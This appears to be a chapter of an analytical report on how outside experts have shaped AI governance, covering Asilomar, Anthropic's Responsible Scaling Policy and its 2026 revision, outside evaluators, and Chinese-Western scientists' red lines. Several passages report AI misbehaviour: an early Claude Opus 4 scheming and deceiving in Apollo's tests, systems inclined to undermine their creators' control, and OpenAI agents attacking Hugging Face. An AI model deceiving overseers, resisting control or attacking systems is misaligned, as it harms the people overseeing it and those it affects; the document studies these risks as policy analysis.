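His second explanation is bargaining power rather than expertise. Most AI researchers are employees, and bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree. In the late 2010s, specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and companies struggled to find enough of them. A researcher who threatened to leave could therefore do serious harm to an employer and easily find another job.

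The clearest success on Belfield's list is the campaign against Project Maven, an American military programme that Google was working on. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing it, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees' demand, how it reached management and the company's decision are all on record, which makes this better evidence of influence than the 2017 principles. However, it supports the bargaining explanation more than Haas's theory, because Google's managers did not need experts to explain the contract's purpose and gave it up after their employees made it harder to keep.

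The result did not last, either. Google published AI principles in June 2018 that included a pledge not to develop weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The employees had won a decision but had not secured a rule that bound management. Before the removal, during another dispute over a censored search engine for China, two Google employees had complained that opposing one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

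### Lessons from nuclear arms control

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from the nuclear precedents for controlling military AI. Once governments build norms into institutions, those norms can slow a weapon's spread. Organised epistemic communities can get arms control started. Many military uses of AI will be prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce even when people operate them as intended. Maas concluded that a promise of "meaningful human control" over such systems would be largely inadequate.

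The lesson about experts relies on Emanuel Adler's history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That case supports the idea that experts can start the process, but it gives less support to the idea that they can complete it successfully, because Soviet leaders had several other reasons to accept limits. Belfield acknowledged that some scholars doubted whether the AI community was united enough on military questions to play the same role.

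Maas was also writing about states, which can sign treaties and already have experience with arms control. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a disagreement over whether the nuclear analogy helps. Supporters find it useful for understanding strategic competition, while opponents think it distracts from what is new about AI. Its usefulness probably depends on the problem. The logic of two rivals who both fear falling behind carries over fairly well, but counting and inspecting weapons does not, because software is much easier to copy and hide than a missile.

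### How the community formed

Maas and Belfield both worked from the outside in, starting with a theory and asking whether AI researchers fitted it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community brings in members and produces knowledge. The team worked at Princeton CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy. They used the concept of an epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows, and examined four places where members form and spread their ideas:

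1. Web forums and career advice, through which people meet the community and decide to work on AI safety.
2. Forecasting of how AI will develop.
3. Research on AI safety, much of which circulates on the community's own forums.
4. Prize competitions, which reward work on questions that the community considers important.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. These included effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and people who study threats to human survival. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas have many routes to decision-makers. The community was also helped by a large grant programme that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when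 his company went bankrupt that year, but the community continued.

This is good evidence of shared values and shared ways of judging evidence, two of the four features in Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Many members also share a causal belief that the danger is inherent in AI and separate from how people use it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical essay, traces this belief to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

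A common policy aim is harder to find. Some members join frontier labs because they think careful people should build advanced AI first, while others want the labs to stop. Both groups want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they would give a company's leaders opposite advice. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth without examining its rivals closely, so their study cannot show whether AI safety researchers are more closed or more influential than other critics of AI. The fact that members work inside a company also does not show that they changed what it did.

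### Who was in the room

Like Berg, the institute made its 2017 meeting invitation-only. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the restricted attendance let people with a stake in AI decide which of its dangers the public should discuss. They write that the institute "co-opted" problematic aspects of the Asilomar model, meaning that it borrowed them. In Philip Selznick's sense, co-optation would instead mean that the labs had absorbed their critics.

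Blue and Hogan object that the principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority. They think this draws attention away from harms already documented by researchers, such as discriminatory software and surveillance. They also argue that the process excluded the public from setting the agenda and strengthened the industry's control over regulation. The 2017 participants included company heads and discussed machines that did not yet exist, whereas the biologists of 1975 had mostly worked on public money and discussed laboratory hazards they knew something about.

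Blue and Hogan get some details wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, several times the number on the institute's list, and describe Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, as absent. Conn lists both her and Kate Crawford, with whom she founded the AI Now Institute later that year. Blue and Hogan also say the sessions covered ways to get around regulation, but the question in the published programme was how to update laws and treaties. They are right, however, that several leading researchers on discrimination in AI, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on the list.

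The best support for their argument comes from the biologists. In 2000 many of the organisers of the original conference returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials. They agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests created conflicts for the scientists. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible. He added that once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late", and by that standard the AI meeting was probably already late.

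Inviting more critics to the 2017 Asilomar meeting would have made its principles more representative but no more binding, because somebody with the authority to enact them would still have been needed. The residents' panel that examined recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 had an effect because the city council could turn its advice into law.

### Disagreement and insularity

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had called for a moratorium before the meeting, and several gave up their own experiments. Most people who signed the 2023 letter weren't training such systems, and the leading labs continued their work.

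Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues opposed the letter, arguing that it exaggerated what AI systems could do and shifted attention away from the companies responsible for them. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories but notes that leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed. LeCun, who worked for Meta and had shared the 2018 prize with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

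This division matters because a decision-maker can choose the experts who agree with it, as the European Union and the United States did over growth hormones in cattle. Meta employed an eminent scientist who rejected the warning. A very short statement can also hide disagreements among its signatories, who could agree that the risk deserved attention but want different policies.

Researchers do not agree on what AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, which would bring in work on bias and privacy. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers talk about their work, especially their focus on catastrophes. The broad definition would give the field more allies, but they would share fewer causal beliefs, and Cross expects a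 less cohesive community to be less persuasive.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths. One of these is criticism from people with no reason to be sympathetic. The Ozone Trends Panel benefited greatly from such criticism, because DuPont's own scientist helped to test the evidence. Even a good paper has not passed a comparable test if AI safety researchers publish and discuss it mainly among themselves.

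In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, AI safety researchers were asked what mistakes their community had made, and some said it had been too insular. The interviewer also asked them to rely on their own model of the world and avoid deferring to other people, which was sensible because many people in the field read the same forums.

Insularity is only partly a choice. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could afford to train a language model, because it needed only a handful of specialised chips. Training the most capable models now takes money and equipment that few institutions outside the AI labs have. Researchers who want to study these models have to work for a lab, get its permission, or make do with what it releases.

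### How a frontier lab differs from earlier decision-makers

A frontier lab competes with other private companies, employs many of the experts who might restrain it, and controls much of the evidence about its products. None of the earlier decision-makers did all three.

| Decision-maker | Private competitor | Employs many of the experts | Controls access to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Yes | Yes | Yes, for training and unreleased models |
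| US government on the bomb, 1945 to 1950 | No | Yes | Yes, through secrecy |
| Soviet government on nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Yes, including its test sites |
| DuPont on CFCs | Yes | A few | Only in part |
| NIH on recombinant DNA | No | No, but it funded many | No |

DuPont is the only private competitor among the earlier cases. Like DuPont, an AI lab has reason to prefer limits that also bind its rivals, since it may lose customers and staff if it slows down alone. But DuPont could sell more expensive replacements for CFCs to the same industries, while a lab that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

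The American bomb project is the closest precedent for AI labs employing the experts. James Franck and his colleagues worked for the project they were trying to influence, and secrecy prevented them from taking their case to the public. Lab employees have more freedom, because they can resign, publish or join a competitor. They also know things that outsiders do not. But they may tend to trust their own experiments, as Grace found biologists did, and their pay often depends on the company's success.

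In some labs the expert and the decision-maker are the same person. Amodei sat on a panel about technical safety research at the 2017 meeting and now runs Anthropic. If he adopts a safety measure, it is hard to tell whether experts influenced the company or its leader acted on views he already held. Peter Haas created the same difficulty when he counted the American ozone negotiators as members of the community that influenced them.

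The closest precedent for AI labs' control over evidence about their models is governments' control over nuclear evidence. Seismologists could detect Soviet tests from abroad, but they needed Moscow's permission to put instruments near the test site. Outside researchers can likewise test a released model, but they need the company's permission to examine one still in development. DuPont had less control because, although it held the figures on CFC production, anyone with the right instrument could measure the air.

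NIH shares none of the three features strongly. It was a public agency, most of the scientists worked for universities, and they could study the hazards in their own laboratories. The precedent that AI researchers copied most closely therefore fits a frontier lab least well. NIH could also enforce the biologists' rules because it paid for most of the research. Frontier labs raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a public funder can't enforce rules on them by withholding grants.

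## Outside experts and AI companies' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

Frontier labs have tried to restrain themselves mainly through frontier safety policies, in which they promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Researchers at a small non-profit developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. Eleven other companies followed, and California, New York and the European Union later included the idea in their laws. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known part of its policy, a pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

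### METR and the first policy

The non-profit was the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested whether language models could act on their own, for example by copying themselves to another computer and earning money to keep running. The team became a separate organisation, METR, at the end of 2023.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He hoped companies would work hard on safeguards they had publicly said they needed, because falling short would be embarrassing. He also expected governments to find it easier to require practices that companies had already tried, and wanted companies and governments to agree on which abilities were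 dangerous. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked companies to let outsiders verify that the companies were keeping their commitments, to leave room for criticism, and to avoid changing their policies in a rushed or opaque way. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired it and for helping to design the tests.

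Few experts in the earlier cases received such clear credit from a decision-maker. But Anthropic had already been moving in this direction. *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a company statement from March 2023. In it, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. ARC Evals therefore probably influenced the details and the tests more than Anthropic's willingness to have a policy.

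The experts also had close ties to the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a 2023 forum post, lists Christiano among the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025. These ties made it easier for the idea to reach Anthropic's leaders, but they also make it hard to tell how much outsiders persuaded the leaders and how much the leaders and their friends already believed.

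### How a threshold works

Anthropic (2023) called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which resemble the P1 to P4 levels that NIH set for recombinant DNA. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if, among other things, access to it substantially increased the risk, compared with search engines and textbooks, that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths.

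For biological weapons, the policy worked in three steps:

1. **The threshold.** By 2025 Anthropic had defined it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
2. **The test.** In May 2025 Anthropic described one of its trials in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%.
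3. **The safeguard.** Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

One of the security measures limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. For example, if a model's weights filled a terabyte and a thief could copy only a megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

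The trial had wide margins of error, and writing a good plan is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic later supported a longer laboratory trial but called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended (Anthropic, 2026). The company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

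The 2023 policy also had to deal with models that improve during training. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much computing a model would have needed without better training methods. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 would pass, and the next test would come at 396, above the warning level but below 600. Anthropic would pause there if it lacked the next safeguards.

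Karnofsky says the policy made a real difference to Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. Strong defences needed work from staff in many departments with other priorities, including those who ran the product, dealt with customers' complaints or worked with companies that resold the model. The policy gave all of them a public goal, and an official whose job was to see that they met it. Staff who wanted to weaken a protection knew they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

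This is the best evidence that the idea changed what a lab did. Karnofsky could see the decisions being made, although he had helped invent the policy and was responsible for improving it. He is less sure that the defences were worth the effort.

### From one company to the law

The idea spread quickly, with help from governments. In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, the British government published guidance on "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the research institute IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with this guidance and called the policy a commendable first step, but found gaps in it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

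| Date | Commitment | What the company does at a threshold | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | Pauses unless the required safeguards are ready | None |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Does not release a model whose risk is still "high" after safeguards | None |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | Prepares a plan for security and safer release | None |
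| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Does not develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risk below its own threshold | None |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria it has set out | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Follows its own published framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

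Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own. This is plausible, since the three policies share a structure and the other two appeared three and eight months after Anthropic's. But the British government was also asking all the leading labs for safety policies before its summit, and the labs had already made voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023. Governments may have persuaded the other labs to adopt a policy, while METR and Anthropic supplied a format they could copy.

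Governments have been more willing to require AI companies to have safety policies than to require them to pause. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. Karnofsky says that requiring such policies is a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that governments have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a measure can work without slowing the industry. This makes it easier to pass a law requiring what companies already do.

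### Changes before version 3.0

Anthropic revised its policy several times before dropping the pledge. In October 2024 it published version 2.0 and admitted some lapses, which it lists on its page of updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. In one area it had not designed the tests to give the promised sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. Version 2.0 dropped that figure and allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. It also changed one threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, from an automatic trigger to a prompt for further tests.

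Two later changes came shortly before the rules would have applied:

- In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3.
- On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated ASL-3 eight days later.

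Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the second change. It thought biological misuse would come mainly from large numbers of people jailbreaking a model, so the few employees who could steal one added little risk. But Anthropic changed its standard a week before having to meet it, which gave outsiders good reason to suspect that it could not have passed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published on the day ASL-3 took effect, drew attention to the dropped ASL-4 promise.

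### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has moved the more demanding security standards into those recommendations. It also promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. In these reports it will assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

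Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

It also argued that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher standards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that no company could yet secure a model against the most capable states. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became this dangerous, governments would have seen the evidence and acted. But the tests were ambiguous, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation.

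Karnofsky also gives a reason less flattering to Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expects its reports to be more honest now that a worrying conclusion has milder consequences for the company.

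The new policy still requires a delay in some circumstances, which depend on whether a model is "highly capable". This means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that AI-driven research has doubled the rate of progress. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of such a doubling. If computing and better methods each normally improve AI threefold in a year, together they improve it ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

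If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it promises to delay if necessary to match their standards. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping the general pledge. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

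### The critics' reply

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had chosen careers partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that the policy had always allowed changes, including when competitors did not make similar commitments.

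The early documents support the critics on this point. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and after consulting governments. It added in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic first extended the exception to ordinary competitors in version 2.0 of the policy. In 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

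METR's original proposal was more flexible than Anthropic's first policy. METR suggested that a company might continue its work if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic now keeps part of this condition by promising to report high risks and describe its efforts to persuade policymakers. Karnofsky doubts that a declaration of danger would cause much alarm while the evidence remains unclear.

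Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now see labs' safety commitments as worthless. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

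Karnofsky's point about pressure is convincing, but it also supports a different solution. Anthropic had to judge whether to pause, and would itself suffer from a pause. DuPont had been in the same position with its promise on CFCs. Removing the penalty of a pause makes it easier to judge honestly. Giving the decision to an outsider would also make an honest judgement easier, while keeping the penalty. Anthropic says that no established organisation could yet carry out full external reviews. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create one by committing to work with it.

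### What outside evaluators can see and do

Evaluators work mostly on terms that the labs set. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and compute credits. This protects it from the conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client, but it still depends on the labs for access to unreleased models.

The labs also choose which version of a model an evaluator tests, and when. ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 in 2023, but not the final one, and could not train them further to look for other abilities. METR had access to o3 for about three weeks before OpenAI released it in April 2025. METR warned that the model might be capable of more than the tests showed, because the testing was relatively short and used simple tools.

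Access had improved in some ways by August 2025, when METR reported on GPT-5. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the model was trained. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this requirement and said it did not apply to its other published reports. A reader can't tell whether the approval process changed anything important in the report.

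Findings by outside testers have sometimes led a lab to change a model or its safeguards. In 2025 Apollo Research, an evaluator in London, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in the final version. The British government's AI Security Institute found ways to jailbreak OpenAI's ChatGPT agent before its release that July, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

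In both cases the company had strong reasons of its own to fix the fault, and neither company said the finding had delayed its launch. Anthropic's own researchers had noticed similar behaviour in the early version of Opus 4, so Apollo may have added urgency and publicity more than new information. In both cases evaluators improved a product the company already intended to release, so neither case shows that an evaluator can stop a release the company wants.

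Anthropic's current policy has better terms for reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the staff involved must not have close personal relationships there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic says little about who will pay reviewers, except that their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

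The timing, however, limits the reviewers' influence. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board, and the outside reviewers may receive it up to a week after the board does. Anthropic then asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, but does not yet require this. Under these rules, a reviewer can embarrass the company after a decision but has no formal way to prevent the decision.

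Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Anthropic decides which models are highly capable, so the requirement depends on its own judgement. In other cases, the trust can ask for a review under a power it gained in April 2026.

In February 2026, before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the company's research. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In July it specified that the new threshold would not apply if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify progress that feeds on itself, and steady progress may not be a sign of that. But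 under this definition, AI could do much of the research without triggering an outside review.

Labs have since let outsiders examine more than finished models. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies.

### Did the experts change the companies?

The safeguards against biological misuse are the strongest evidence of the experts' influence. METR helped design a policy, Anthropic credited METR, and Anthropic's staff then built protections that Karnofsky thinks they would not otherwise have achieved. Several other companies have added similar classifiers. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since no lab wants its product linked to a biological attack, and public pressure was growing. The policy seems to have helped the work happen earlier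 and in a more organised way, at least at Anthropic.

Companies may also have adopted the policies to influence coming laws. Anthropic said openly that it hoped to inform legislation, and METR's allies wanted the same, so this motive doesn't show bad faith. But a company could also use a voluntary policy to persuade legislators that nothing stricter was necessary. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some severe harms. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then gave it cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mainly required things the company was already doing. The labs were easier to persuade when the law stayed close to their own practice. This could mean that they had shaped the law, or that legislators had chosen what they could get passed.

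The pause pledge fits a third explanation, that companies kept the form of their policies but loosened the constraints. Anthropic relaxed promises as they came close to applying, and it dropped the general pledge when it expected its models to reach the higher thresholds within about two years. OpenAI had moved partly in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This looks partly like co-optation, because METR's framework helped make the labs look responsible while they kept control over whether to pause, the decision that would have hurt them most. But Anthropic also published more about its risks after rewriting its policy than before, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to protect itself.

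The explanations can all be partly true because they apply to different parts of the policies. Experts appear to have had real influence over safeguards a company could feasibly adopt, and much less over whether it would stop. Karnofsky draws a similar lesson from inside Anthropic. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the company set its higher standards by asking what would make the risk low, without considering whether it could meet them.

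Several kinds of evidence would help weigh these explanations. Anthropic's drafts from before September 2023 could show which thresholds ARC Evals proposed and which ones the company already intended to use. Dated test results could show whether managers knew that a model was about to fail when they changed a rule. Lobbying records would show whether a lab opposed laws that would have made its own recommendations mandatory for everyone. The clearest test would come if an outside evaluator judged that a profitable model ready for release was over a threshold, the company disagreed, and a competitor was about to release something similar. If the company delayed the release anyway, the policy would have constrained it.

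## Scientists' dialogues between China and the West on AI, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because its competitors, some of them in China, had not promised the same. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met unofficially to work out limits on AI that both sides could accept. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which supporters compare to the Pugwash conferences. Governments have also commissioned scientists to assess the risks of AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks. There is no public evidence that the scientists brought those talks about.

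### Four meetings

Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Their co-conveners were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The organisers' own history, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, covers four meetings up to July 2025.

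| Meeting | Main proposals | Who else heard them |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated international action on safety research and regulation | The scientists published them just before the British government's AI summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross | Senior Chinese officials and company heads |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and more research on verification | Policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
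| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that an international body could help verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

The later proposals focused more on enforcement. In the Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces, the scientists suggested that countries could admit AI products to their markets only if the developers met global standards. A developer that ignored the standards at home would then lose customers abroad. In Shanghai, the scientists warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

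The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the dialogues. It says it takes no money from corporate AI labs, but it does not name its donors in its account of the meetings. Chinese research institutes helped host the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. Participants talk in private, as at Pugwash, but end by publishing a statement with their names on it.

AI companies also spoke with Chinese experts more directly. Ngày Nay's *Báo Financial Times*, a Vietnamese summary of Financial Times reporting, describes private meetings in July and October 2023 between OpenAI, Anthropic, the Canadian company Cohere, and experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions. They discussed technical cooperation and some specific policy proposals.

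### Following the red lines

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed the Beijing statement. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, some British government officials, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. They agreed that no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
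2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The fifth line protects the other four, because a system that can fool its testers could cross any of them unnoticed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls on governments to enforce the lines through domestic regulation and international cooperation. Some of its wording is vague. For example, whether the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed the fourth line depends on how much harm counts as serious.

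On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, was among them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name them or report any action they took afterwards.

Two months later, Brian Tse argued at the international AI summit in Seoul for an urgent consensus on red lines. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which published his remarks. He said governments should take precautions because nobody could predict how AI would develop.

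The closest match to the red lines in an official text comes from that summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that models could pose severe risks if they could deceive people or replicate without "explicit human approval", a phrase the Beijing signatories had also used. The red lines could plausibly have influenced the text through British officials, who had signed the Beijing statement and whose country co-hosted the summit. But ARC Evals' tests and Anthropic's first safety policy had already covered self-copying in 2023, so the ministers' drafters could have taken the idea from that work instead. China did not sign the ministers' statement, although the red lines came from a meeting in its capital.

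In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee warned in an AI safety framework that future systems might replicate themselves and seek power. The scientists had told officials much the same six months earlier. However, the framework does not credit the dialogue, and its drafters could have read Western research directly. China and the United States had also signed a declaration at the British summit in November 2023 that mentioned cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control.

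The term "red lines" is even weaker evidence, because Chinese officials have long used it for many kinds of limits, such as the minimum area of farmland. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* reports that government advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, wanted red lines to protect jobs and data, goals that have little to do with machines copying themselves.

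It is also hard to show that the statement influenced companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed it in March 2024, and Zhipu was one of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety policies. But the other 15 companies made that promise even though their chief executives had not signed the statement, and ByteDance did not make it although its head of research, Li Hang, had signed. Zhang's support may have made Zhipu easier to persuade, but the British and South Korean governments were asking companies to join anyway.

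The clearest acknowledgements come from other experts and forums. The scientists in Venice asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted that the dialogues had explored a concept similar to its own proposed red lines on AI behaviour. These references show that the idea of red lines spread among experts, but early drafts of the Seoul and Chinese documents would be better evidence of whether it changed an official decision.

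### Assessments that governments commission

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which countries at the 2023 British summit commissioned. This role gives him much better official access than the dialogues do, but the report reviews the evidence and does not recommend policies.

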